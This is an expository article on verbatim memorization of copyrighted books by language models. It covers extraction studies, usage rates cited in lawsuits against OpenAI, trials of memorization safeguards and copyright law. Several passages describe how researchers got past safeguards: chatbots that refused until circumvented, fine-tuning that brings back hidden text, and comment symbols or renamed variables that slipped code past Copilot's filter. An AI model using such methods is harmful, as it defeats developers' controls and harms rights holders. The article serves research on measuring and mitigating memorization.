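Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word made it output arbitrary memorized text, but authors and publishers want to know how much of a particular book a model can reproduce. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this. Some gave the models pieces of the book itself and one gave them plot summaries, which affects how much of the output could have been copied from the prompt.

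### Testing a book passage by passage

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. For each 100-token passage, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They started a new passage every ten characters, so *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters, yielded about 27,000 overlapping tests.

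A passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of generating it, or one in a thousand attempts. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average, 50 times in a row, which rarely happens with prose it hasn't memorized. Some passages were far above the threshold. Llama 1 30B gave one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 35.2 percent, so a user would need about three attempts to get it.

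By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. Corpus counts average over passages from many sources, so a model can have a low average and still contain a complete novel.

The tests overlap heavily because outsiders usually don't know how a developer split the books for training, and a passage may be easier to extract from one starting point than from another. To map a book, the researchers gave each character the highest probability of any tested answer that included it. An answer of 50 tokens is roughly 200 characters long, so each character gets the best of about twenty results. This is a good way to find memorized passages, but a high score across the whole map doesn't mean the model would write out the book in a single run.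 Llama 3.1 70B did write out *Harry Potter* in a single run, producing the near-exact copy that Lemley and Cooper describe.

Across all the tests, the researchers show the model nearly the entire book, 50 tokens at a time, but each prompt is short and seldom contains the 50 tokens that follow it. The model can copy a name or a repeated phrase from the prompt, and in a few places, such as the refrain of a song, it could copy most of the answer. A search tool can't have helped, because the researchers calculated the probabilities directly from the model.

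### Whole books from commercial chatbots

The open models in that study continue whatever text they receive. Commercial chatbots hold conversations, and their developers add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, typically a sentence or two, and if the model continued it roughly correctly, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers got around their safeguards.

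A copy of a whole novel will contain small errors, so an exact match is too strict a test. Ahmed and colleagues used a measure they call near-verbatim recall, in which "recall" means the share of the book that they recovered:

1. Find the stretches of words that match exactly and occur in the same order in the book and the output.
2. Join neighbouring stretches if no more than two words separate them, then discard any that are shorter than 20 words.
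3. Join the remaining stretches across gaps of up to ten words, then discard any that are shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words that are left, m, and divide by the number of words in the book, |B|:

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

Matching stretches are also joined only if the gaps between them are about equally long in both texts. Suppose a model reproduces 50 words of a 1,000-word story, gets one word wrong, reproduces 40 more, changes six words and reproduces another 30. The three stretches join into one block with 120 matching words, for a score of 12 percent. An isolated match of 80 words would not count. The measure also ignores passages in the wrong order, so it tends to understate how much the model recited.

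| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

*Results for* Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone, *from Ahmed and colleagues.*

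The table mostly shows the best runs the researchers obtained, and the settings differed between models, so it isn't a ranking. GPT-4.1's figure is low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, which doesn't show that it hasn't memorized the rest. Even 4 percent of this book is about 3,200 words.

*Harry Potter* was also an unusually favourable case. The researchers tried 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them, and most runs recovered 10 percent of the book or less. Claude reproduced more than 94 percent each of *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. GPT-4.1 produced no text from *A Game of Thrones* that counted as copied. It wrote a scene with the book's characters and events in different words, much as Llama had done with *Sandman Slim*.

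As a control, the researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had been trained. None of the models could continue its opening. This failure and the 100-word minimum for blocks both make guessing an unlikely explanation for the other results.

Copying from the researchers' prompts can't explain the results either, because they supplied only the book's opening. The model's earlier answers stayed in the context, so it could copy recurring names and phrases from them, as Llama could in its recital, but it couldn't copy a chapter it hadn't yet produced. Sometimes a model repeated an earlier passage, as Claude did at length with *The Great Gatsby*. These repeats may well be copied from the model's own output, but they don't raise the score, because the measure counts each part of the book only once.

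A chatbot with web access could also fetch a book and copy it, which would look like recall. The results for Gemini and Grok make this unlikely. *Frankenstein* is out of copyright and free to read online, so it should have been the easiest book to look up. Yet Gemini's longest block from it was 448 words and Grok's was 275, compared with thousands of words from *Harry Potter*. This argument doesn't apply to Claude, which recited both books at length, though a search tool would still have had to find the full text of *Harry Potter*, which is in copyright.

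Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot's menu. When the researchers checked again on December 9, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Books recovered from plot summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) prompted models with plot summaries instead of opening passages to continue. They divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize the plot of each one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 (trained them a little further on a small dataset) to expand such summaries into full text in the author's style. Finally, they gave the models summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning and collected 100 attempts at each excerpt.

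Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote scenes that fitted the summaries but never matched more than 26 consecutive words of a book. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. The choice of author for fine-tuning hardly mattered. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also recited books by more than 30 other authors. Murakami's novels don't contain those books, so the models must have memorized the text before fine-tuning.

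This figure of 85 to 90 percent is not comparable with Claude's 95.8 percent. Liu and colleagues count a word as recovered if it belongs to a matching run of at least five words in any of the 100 attempts. Ahmed and colleagues required 100 words in the right order, in a single run through the book. Most of the text that Liu and colleagues recovered came in short pieces:

| Length of the matching run | Fine-tuned on a different author | Fine-tuned on the same author |
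|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

*Share of the recovered words, from Liu and colleagues.*

When the fine-tuning used a different author, the models recovered an average of 48.5 percent of a book. If 5.6 percent of that was in runs of 50 words or more, such runs made up about 3 percent of a typical book. The share was much higher for the most memorized books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in such runs, and 43.6 percent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

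This design could separate recall from copying more cleanly than the other two, because a summary can describe what happens without giving the model any of the author's sentences, but the summaries often contained exact phrases from the books. Cooper's objection to counting short matches affects most of the total, since three quarters or more of the recovered words are in runs of five to nine words.

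Copying from the summary can't explain the long runs. An excerpt has at most 500 words and its summary is about half as long, so the summary can't contain a run of 460 words. The models also often recited a different part of the book from the one summarized, which they can't have copied from the summary. This is about the strongest evidence against copying in the study. For example, one excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* came up in response to 23 different summaries.

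The researchers also tested whether the fine-tuning task itself could produce the effect. They fine-tuned models on machine-written stories and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The share of matching words rose only slightly, and there were almost no long runs, while fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the original training data almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories, so only the novels restored the models' access to text they had stored. Style could also explain the difference, since Woolf's prose is much closer to Atwood's than a machine-written story is likely to be, and the comparison used only one test book. Still, the control shows that learning to expand summaries isn't enough to make a model recite.

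The three models recovered much more from some books than from others, and these were largely the same books for each model, with correlations of at least 0.90. Liu and colleagues attribute this similarity to shared training data. But the models also received the same summaries, so some of the similarity could come from summaries that kept more of the original wording. It could also come from some books having prose that is easier to guess.

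The researchers compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after its developers trained it to converse. The earlier version recited a great deal of text, while the chat version recited almost none. Fine-tuning the chat version on Murakami's writing brought most of the text back, so conversational training had hidden the text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5.

### How often models recite in ordinary use

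All three studies tried to recover as much text as possible, so they don't show how often someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a news summary receives a passage from a copyrighted book. The largest counts come from lawsuits by news publishers and authors against OpenAI, and both sides have an interest in the result.

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim repetition. The resulting rate, 0.00012 percent, is the most quoted figure. It appears in OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief submitted on September 4. In the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) reported 14 cases from 212 books in a sample of the same size. PPC Land, a trade news site, gives another count for the articles.

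| Text | Source of the count | Conversations | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | One in 830,000 |
| News articles | Opening reports by both sides' experts | 108 million | 68 | One in 1.6 million |
| Books | OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | One in 1.4 million |
| Books | The authors | 108 million | 31 | One in 3.5 million |

*Counts from OpenAI's two briefs and PPC Land. The rates follow from the counts.*

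Most of the passages would be too short to count as extraction by the usual 50-token standard. The two longest from news articles had 29 and 43 words. Twelve of the 14 from books had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122.

The rates are low partly because most of the conversations have nothing to do with a news article or a novel. They also count only text that belongs to the parties in these lawsuits. They are therefore a poor guide to what happens when somebody asks about a particular book. Even a very low rate can produce many cases in a service of this size. At one in 830,000, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 passages from these publishers' articles.

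The publishers reject the sample itself. In a motion from July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the first lawsuit began and of replacing about a tenth of those chosen for the sample. They also say the remaining text was hard to search because so much of it was blacked out, including their own names and web addresses. They asked the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample, and PPC Land reported that the request was still pending in September. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the figure again in October. According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main dispute in early November.

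The deletions would distort the rate only if the missing conversations were unusual. They may have been, since some were chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary, and people may do this more often when trying to get around a paywall. But the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent in the data they had, no higher than OpenAI's.

OpenAI also runs a filter that blocks some recited text, so the rate could understate how often the model itself would recite. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over 88 million conversations from before the filter existed, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together with the original 20 million, these presumably make up the 108 million in the table. Even if all 31 of the authors' cases came from the older conversations, the rate there would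 be only about one in 2.8 million. So the filter doesn't seem to have hidden much everyday recitation from these books.

Some of the matches may come from an article that the user pasted in or that ChatGPT fetched from the web, rather than from recall. The publishers complain that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages. Including more of them might well raise the count, but the increase would not show what the weights contain.

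OpenAI's expert also ran tests with known prompts. Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles led to more than 68,000 answers, none of which repeated an article. When the expert tried to make ChatGPT recite 19 articles, it produced an average of 2.3 percent of their text. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on models the public can't use. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those.

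These lawsuits concern models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and the newest models in the three book studies date from 2025. The results may not hold for models released since mid-2026, which could have memorized more text or have better safeguards.

In the authors' case, their expert gave OpenAI's models passages from the books and told them to continue word for word. After more than 5.3 million prompts, the longest result was 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62 percent of the book. The result is also more than fifteen times as long as the longest book passage the company's expert found in the 20 million conversations.

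## Trials of safeguards inside and around the model

A developer who wants a model to recite less training data can change its training, edit the finished model, or filter its output. An ideal safeguard would stop recall from the weights without affecting copying from the prompt, so that a user could still paste in a contract and get clause nine back word for word. Most trials measure how much recall a safeguard removes and how much general ability the model loses, but very few also check whether the model can still copy from the prompt.

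### Removing attention heads

A model can often lose many of its attention heads with little effect on its ordinary predictions. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked for such heads in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They gave every head an on-off switch and trained only the switches, penalizing each head that stayed on and any rise in perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This turned off 729 of the 1,200 heads. The full model could reproduce the exact 32-token continuations of 5,540 sequences, and the pruned model reproduced 473 of them. Perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

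Turning off 729 heads at random cut the count further, to 330, but raised perplexity to 146.82. A model that can barely write English can't recite either, so a low count means little without a measure of ability. The paper lists the same counts for removing 558 random heads as for 729, at all three passage lengths it tested, so one set may be wrong. In Pythia 2.8B, removing the chosen heads worked better than removing random ones on both measures. The model completed 2,875 of 20,000 sequences, against 4,326 after random pruning, and had less than half the perplexity.

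The improvement on WikiText is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks, because the researchers used other WikiText articles to choose which heads to prune. They chose a different set for a second test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. They didn't report how a model pruned for one test did on the other.

The proposed explanation for the drop in recitation is attention saturation. A head is saturated at a position if it puts more than 95 percent of its attention on a single token. In the full GPT-2 XL, this happened 1.76 times as often on memorized text as on other text, and the saturated heads more often attended to the same token. After pruning, the ratio for the remaining heads was 1.32. Pruning also made the model's predictions less certain on memorized text, where the average gap between the scores of its two most likely next tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86.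 A gap of 7.68 makes the top token about 2,200 times as probable as the runner-up, and a gap of 3.86 about 47 times. On other text, the gap barely changed.

In this account, many saturated heads together push the model towards one continuation, and pruning weakens this effect. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Saturation, agreement and certainty fell together, and the researchers did not compare memorized text with other text that was equally easy to predict. Saturation also isn't specific to recall. An induction head that has found a match puts nearly all its attention on one token, and so does an idle head using the first token as a sink.

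They report no test of copying from the prompt. In GPT-2 large, the next model down in size, Wang found that copying depended on about a quarter of the heads, so removing three fifths of the heads in GPT-2 XL could seriously damage copying. But Wikipedia articles repeat names constantly, so training the switches probably favoured keeping some copying heads. Running repeated random strings through the pruned model would quickly show whether it can still copy.

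### Steering the model and editing single passages

Activation steering, which other researchers used to push models towards copying or recall, can also target memorized text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, first compare the model with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question. They mark the tokens to which the model gives more probability than the reference does. From the internal states at those tokens, they calculate a direction u that detects such states and a direction v that makes the memorized token less likely. When the model writes, they change its state h only if the detector responds strongly:

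h′ = h − β · (u · h) · v, if |u · h| > ε

Here β sets the strength of the change and ε is the threshold. The share of test sequences that Pythia 6.9B reproduced fell from 89.31 to 6.96 percent, but its perplexity rose from 19.46 to 29.15.

The results on personal data were worse. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B further on records containing personal details. With three copies of each record in the training data, steering cut full reproduction from 77 to 1 percent, but the model's utility score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. With eight copies, the model still reproduced 84 percent of the records despite steering. A stricter detector, which acts only after two strong responses in a row, lowered utility less but also prevented less reproduction.

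The comparison with a reference model should help keep the detector from mistaking copying from the prompt for recitation, because the reference model also receives the prompt and predicts copied words about as well. But during use the detector receives only the internal state, and it may respond to copied text that produces a state similar to that of recitation. The main experiments don't test this.

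In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's weights, one passage at a time. Each unit in an MLP layer contributes its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly the unit responds. They find the units that contribute most to a memorized token's score and edit their output vectors to lower it. They tested this on 634 passages of 20 tokens each that OLMo 7B reproduced closely.

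After the new method made at most five edits per passage, the model could still produce 24.45 percent of the passages in at least one of 21 attempts. REVS, an earlier editing method, left 32.02 percent reproducible and used an average of 376 edits. The ranking reversed under greedy decoding alone, where REVS left 12.62 percent and the new method left 14.51 percent. REVS also did better on the three other models tested.

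Allowing twenty edits per passage reduced recovery to 2.05 percent, but the edits spoiled 53.34 percent of the correct predictions that the researchers checked in other contexts needing the same tokens. Even five edits spoiled 19.31 percent, compared with 4.06 percent for REVS. If an edit stops a model from writing "Privet" when it recalls the novel, the model may also get the word wrong when a user pastes in the page and asks for a quotation, though Hakimi and colleagues didn't test that case.

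Damage also grows with the number of passages. With five edits for each of 50 passages, perplexity rose by only 1.30 from a baseline of 16.59. With 100 passages, far fewer than the thousands of this length in a single novel, it rose by an average of 52.88, though the increase varied greatly with the order of the edits.

### Cutting circuits that leak personal data

In *PATCH*, Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove leaks of names, places and race all at once. They fine-tuned small models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and looked for the connections inside the models that reveal these details. For each type of detail, they ran the same kind of search as Lasy and colleagues on 1,000 pairs of extracts that differed only in that detail, such as "Berlin" and "New York". They selected the connections that ranked in the top 1 or 5 percent for all three types and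 replaced their values with zeros or averages.

They then had each model write 10,000 texts from an empty prompt. GPT-2 Medium revealed 8.5 percent of the personal details in its training data before the edit and 1.2 percent after it. Its perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. The paper's abstract gives the overall reduction as up to 65 percent, but its results give 80 to 86 percent.

Leaks can remain useful to an attacker even when they become rarer. When Hughes and colleagues combined the edit with differentially private training in GPT-2 Large, the model revealed only about 1 percent of the details, but about 80 percent of the details it produced were genuine, so an attacker could trust most of them.

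The prompts were empty, so the leaks did not come from copying a user's text. However, the search for the circuit used extracts from judgments, and a judgment typically repeats the applicant's name many times. Some of the connections may copy a name from earlier in the document, and cutting those could make the model confuse the people in a contract or medical file that a user supplies. Perplexity averages over every word, so it could easily hide such errors.

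### An edit that mostly spares reading

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a safeguard can remove a model's recall of training data while preserving its ability to read from the prompt. The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Average curvature is high for directions that many texts use and low for a direction that only one memorized passage uses, because moving the weights in that direction sharply raises the loss on that passage but hardly affects the loss on others.

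The researchers estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens of text and removed the low-curvature directions from three MLP layers of OLMo 2 7B. They used memorized text to choose which layers to edit, but the edit itself didn't target particular passages. The share of passages the model completed exactly fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent on a set of memorized training passages, and from 99.9 to 16.1 percent on a separate set of historical quotations. After an older method that learns from examples of memorized text was applied, the model could still recite 60 percent of the quotations, which suggests that the method had mostly learned to suppress the examples it was given.

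| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Answering questions with the source text in the prompt | 93 to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3 to 16% |

*Effect of the edit on OLMo 2 7B, from Merullo and colleagues.*

The edit left the attention heads alone, which probably helps explain why the model could still read from its prompt. But the edit harmed arithmetic and recall of facts. In one problem, the edited model set out every step correctly and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Knowledge of rare facts, such as who runs a particular company, suffered far more than knowledge of common ones.

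Answering a question from a supplied document is also much easier than quoting a page of it. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of each correct copied token from 99.9 to 99 percent. The chance of getting a five-token answer right falls only from 99.5 to 95 percent, but the chance of a perfect 300-token quotation falls from 74 to 5 percent. The results in the table therefore suggest that models can still use a supplied document to answer questions, but they don't show whether models can still copy long passages verbatim.

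A newer approach, described in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a layer just before the step that scores the vocabulary. During training, this bottleneck layer adds noise to the model's final internal states and learns to pass on less detail. Llama 3.1 8B originally had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing each of 1,506 overlapping passages from *Animal Farm*. The bottleneck reduced the number of such passages to 106. An ordinary added layer, trained on the same data without the noise, reduced it to 502, so most of the drop didn't depend on the bottleneck. For *Crime and Punishment*, 957 of 1,432 such passages remained with the bottleneck.

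The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.0 to 59.8, and the model generated text about 10 percent more slowly. This layer acts after the model has merged what it copied with what it recalled, so it is less likely than an edit to particular MLP layers to treat the two differently. El Zein and colleagues did not test copying. They point out that the memorized text is still in the weights. Anyone who downloads such a model could remove the layer.

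### Training that memorizes less

Deduplication leaves many altered copies in the training data, so some developers also change what the model learns from each text. Goldfish loss ignores the model's error on a small share of tokens. It selects those tokens based on the words just before them, so it skips the same ones in every exact copy of a passage, and the model never learns to supply them from that passage. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes a version that skips 2 percent of tokens, selected based on the preceding 50. In test models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, this version kept verbatim recall low without harming performance on other tasks.

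At that rate, a 500-token passage contains about ten gaps that the model has to guess. But a 10-token phone number has an 82 percent chance of containing no gap, so the method should protect long passages better than short secrets. The method is also weak against altered copies, because changing one word changes which of the next 50 tokens are skipped. A model that sees several versions may therefore learn every token from one version or another.

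Goldfish loss probably does little harm to a model's ability to copy from its prompt. When Şahin and colleagues ignored the loss on nearly a third of tokens during training, chosen at random, their model still repeated random strings almost as accurately as one trained normally.

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the model. During training, the developer caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. A training method M satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

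P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If a model is trained with differential privacy and ε and δ are small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without any one example. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model trained this way. Its developers prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50 exactly. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorized a detectable amount.

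The guarantee weakens quickly if many examples contain the same text, because ε grows in proportion to the number of those examples. Differential privacy therefore offers more assurance about a private letter than about a novel quoted on thousands of websites. It can also make the model worse at predicting text. In the experiments of Hughes and colleagues, it raised perplexity to between 1.5 and 7.9 times its original level.

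Both methods did poorly in a comparison by Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, which looked at models trained further on sensitive records. Goldfish loss hardly reduced memorization, while differential privacy reduced it to the level of an untrained model only by giving up most of what the extra training had gained. Their own method splits the records in half, trains a reference model on one half, and trains the main model on the other with a penalty on every token for which

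log p(token) − log p_reference(token) > ε

Here ε is a threshold, usually zero. Both models can learn how people write addresses, so the penalty doesn't affect that. Only the main model has seen a particular person's address, so the penalty applies once the main model predicts that address better than the reference model does. This brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with only minor drawbacks, but the researchers didn't test the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

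One of their datasets is especially useful for comparing copying with recall. It contains invented files on job applicants, and the model learns to copy an applicant's email, phone number and address from the file in its prompt. The researchers then remove the file and ask again, so a right answer has to come from the weights. The model began to memorize the answers only when training continued past the point where it did best on new applicants. Training a model to copy can therefore also teach it to recall, even though the training task doesn't require recall.

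### Unlearning and later fine-tuning

Unlearning is meant to remove a text that a model has already memorized. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that trains a model to assign lower probability to chosen stories. The test used English and Dutch models that had learned the stories through fine-tuning. Exact matches fell to zero, and resemblance in style and content fell but did not disappear. The paper concludes that unlearning reduces the legal risk but does not guarantee compliance.

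*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a model on harmless, loosely related text can restore text it was supposed to have unlearned. In one case, fine-tuning on text about a novel's characters brought back passages from the novel. Sentence structure matters as well as subject. Fine-tuning on text with similar sentence structure changes the weights in much the same direction as fine-tuning on the forgotten text itself.

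The same weakness appeared when training on Murakami's novels made chatbots recite other authors, and Cooper considers it well established that fine-tuning can make a model output memorized text. A safeguard that only blocks access to the text may therefore fail as soon as a customer fine-tunes the model for a new task. The danger is greatest for models that anyone can download, but some companies also let customers fine-tune their commercial models.

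### Filters on the output

A filter outside the model can block text without determining where it came from. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of, say, ten tokens that occurs in the training data, the filter sets its probability to zero, so the model outputs a different one. The check uses a compact index that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally flags one that isn't stored. For the Pile, the index takes up 1.6 gigabytes if it covers only repeated ten-token sequences and 40.5 gigabytes if it covers all of them.

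The filter blocks exact copies, but near-copies get past it. When it blocked the next word of a memorized passage, the model would often make a spelling mistake, change the spacing or replace "and" with "&", then continue the passage. Using a looser measure of similarity, Ippolito and colleagues counted up to twice as many memorized passages as an exact-match test found.

The researchers also got around the filter in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, which could block suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Copilot didn't complete a famous function from the computer game *Quake* at first, but it wrote out the whole function as a comment when the researchers put a comment symbol at the start of each line. Giving the variables French names also worked. The models in these tests are old, but the flaw lies in exact matching, so a better model would probably vary the text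 in even more ways.

Exact matching also blocks too much. The filter compares the output with the training data but doesn't check whether the user supplied the same words. A user who pastes in a common software licence and asks for its third paragraph could get it back with odd substitutions.

Suppose a filter finds 1,000 outputs that match a protected collection of books and articles. In 950, the model is quoting a document from the user's prompt, and in the other 50, it is recalling text from its weights. A filter that blocks every match would be right only 5 percent of the time. Searching the prompt for the same words would clear the 950 quotations and leave the 50 recalled passages, and this check requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

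A detector that reads the model's internal states would do worse here. If it were 90 percent accurate on both kinds of output, it would correctly block 45 recalled passages but wrongly block 95 quotations, so only about a third of its blocks would be right. The best detectors of an answer's source are roughly that accurate on short answers, and less accurate when the answer is available from both the prompt and the training data.

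The model may have produced some of the 950 quotations partly from its weights. This hardly matters for privacy, because the user already has the words. However, the search should cover only text that the user supplied or is allowed to see, because a prompt can also contain a company's hidden instructions or somebody else's file.

### Where internal signals could still help

A text search can't show whether a model recalled a passage from training when the prompt contains the passage's meaning but not its wording. Suppose a user pastes in a page of a German novel and asks for an English translation, and the output matches forty words of a published one. The model may have translated the page itself and chosen the same obvious phrasing, or it may have recalled the published version. A plot summary in the prompt raises the same problem. An internal signal could help if it showed, word by word,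 how much the model relied on the prompt.

If the model recited a passage earlier in the conversation, a search of the whole context would find it there and wrongly treat a second recital as copying. Recording who wrote each passage solves this within one conversation, but not if the user copies the answer into a new one. A signal recorded when the model first produces the passage could mark it as recalled from training data before it becomes ordinary context.

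Evidence that the model was drawing on memorized text is probably most useful for detecting near-copies. A filter with looser matching catches misspelled and translated copies but also blocks more innocent text. Such evidence could justify looser matching for the outputs where it appears and stricter matching for others.

None of the signals measured so far is ready for use in a filter that flags recited training data but allows quotations from the prompt. The large gap in scores that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found on memorized text would be easy to monitor, but a model is also very certain when it copies from its prompt, so a filter that used certainty alone would flag many of those quotations too.

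### What a fair trial would report

A fair trial would report four results for the same model: how much recall the safeguard removes, how much copying remains, how much general ability remains, and whether later fine-tuning undoes the protection. None of the trials of edits and added layers described above reports all four in its main results.

Researchers should measure recall with many prompts and repeated sampling, since greedy decoding reversed the ranking in the work of Hakimi and colleagues. They should also score verbatim recall separately from knowledge of the content, as the copyright tests in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) do. One test compares the model's continuation of a passage with the original, and another uses questions about the facts. With separate scores, researchers can tell whether a model has lost only the ability to recite a news article,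 which a publisher would object to, and can still answer who won the election.

The same tests include a comparison with a model retrained without the text:

privacy leakage = (AUC − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

Here the AUC measures how well an observer can tell the removed texts from texts the model never saw. A value near zero means the unlearned model reveals no more about the removed texts than a model never trained on them. A value far from zero in either direction is a bad sign, because suppressing a text too strongly can also reveal that it was in the training data.

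A test of copying needs at least three sets of passages, each placed in full in the prompt: random strings, ordinary text published after training, and text that the model has memorized. The memorized set is essential because a safeguard might leave copying intact in general but stop the model from quoting the passages it suppresses, even when the user supplies them. If copying gets worse only on that set, the safeguard has suppressed the words themselves instead of the model's recall of them.

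Perplexity alone isn't enough to measure general ability. The edit by Merullo and colleagues raised perplexity only from 19.04 to 22.84 but cut the model's mathematics performance by about a third. A trial should also include random changes of the same size, as the pruning study did, to test whether recitation fell merely because the model got worse.

Finally, the researchers should fine-tune the protected model on unrelated text, and on text similar in style to the memorized text, then repeat the recall tests. They should do the same with an unprotected copy, because fine-tuning can also make an unprotected model recite more. If the two models end up reciting equally often, the safeguard only hid the memorized text and did not remove it.

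## Court rulings and privacy law on memorized text

The outcome of a lawsuit can depend on whether a safeguard removes memorized text or only hides it. If a model's weights are a copy of a novel, a developer may infringe copyright just by keeping the model on a server, even if a filter stops every quotation. If only the output can be a copy, a good filter may be enough to avoid infringement. The dispute is then about whether the company that runs the chatbot or the user who wrote the prompt is responsible for any quotation that gets through.

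### Whether the weights are a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A disk that stores a film is a copy even though nobody can watch the film by looking at the disk, and on this view so is a model whose weights encode a novel. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in 2025, though Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no case in support.

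Lemley and Cooper expect a narrower rule, even though Cooper is an author of both articles. They predict that courts will find a copy in a model only if it is straightforward to extract the work. (Lemley discloses that he used to represent defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.)

Lemley and Cooper argue that whether a model contains a copy of a book depends on how much the user has to supply to get it out. Microsoft Word can produce every *Harry Potter* book, but only if somebody types it in, so nobody would say that Word contains the books. Llama 3.1 70B can produce the first one from just a snippet, and they think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of it. They see no copy of *Sandman Slim*, which they couldn't extract at all. For works that appear only after hundreds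 or thousands of attempts, they tentatively conclude that the model holds a set of ingredients and not a copy.

The test is weakest for this middle group, because the number of attempts needed depends on the decoding rule. Suppose a passage has a probability of 0.1 percent and every alternative has a probability of one in 100 million. Random sampling would take about 1,000 attempts on average to produce the passage. Beam search, which keeps several promising continuations at each step and returns the most probable one it finds, could produce it every time. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this. The same weights could therefore count as a copy under one decoding rule and not under another, and a better rule could make a model count as a copy years after its release.

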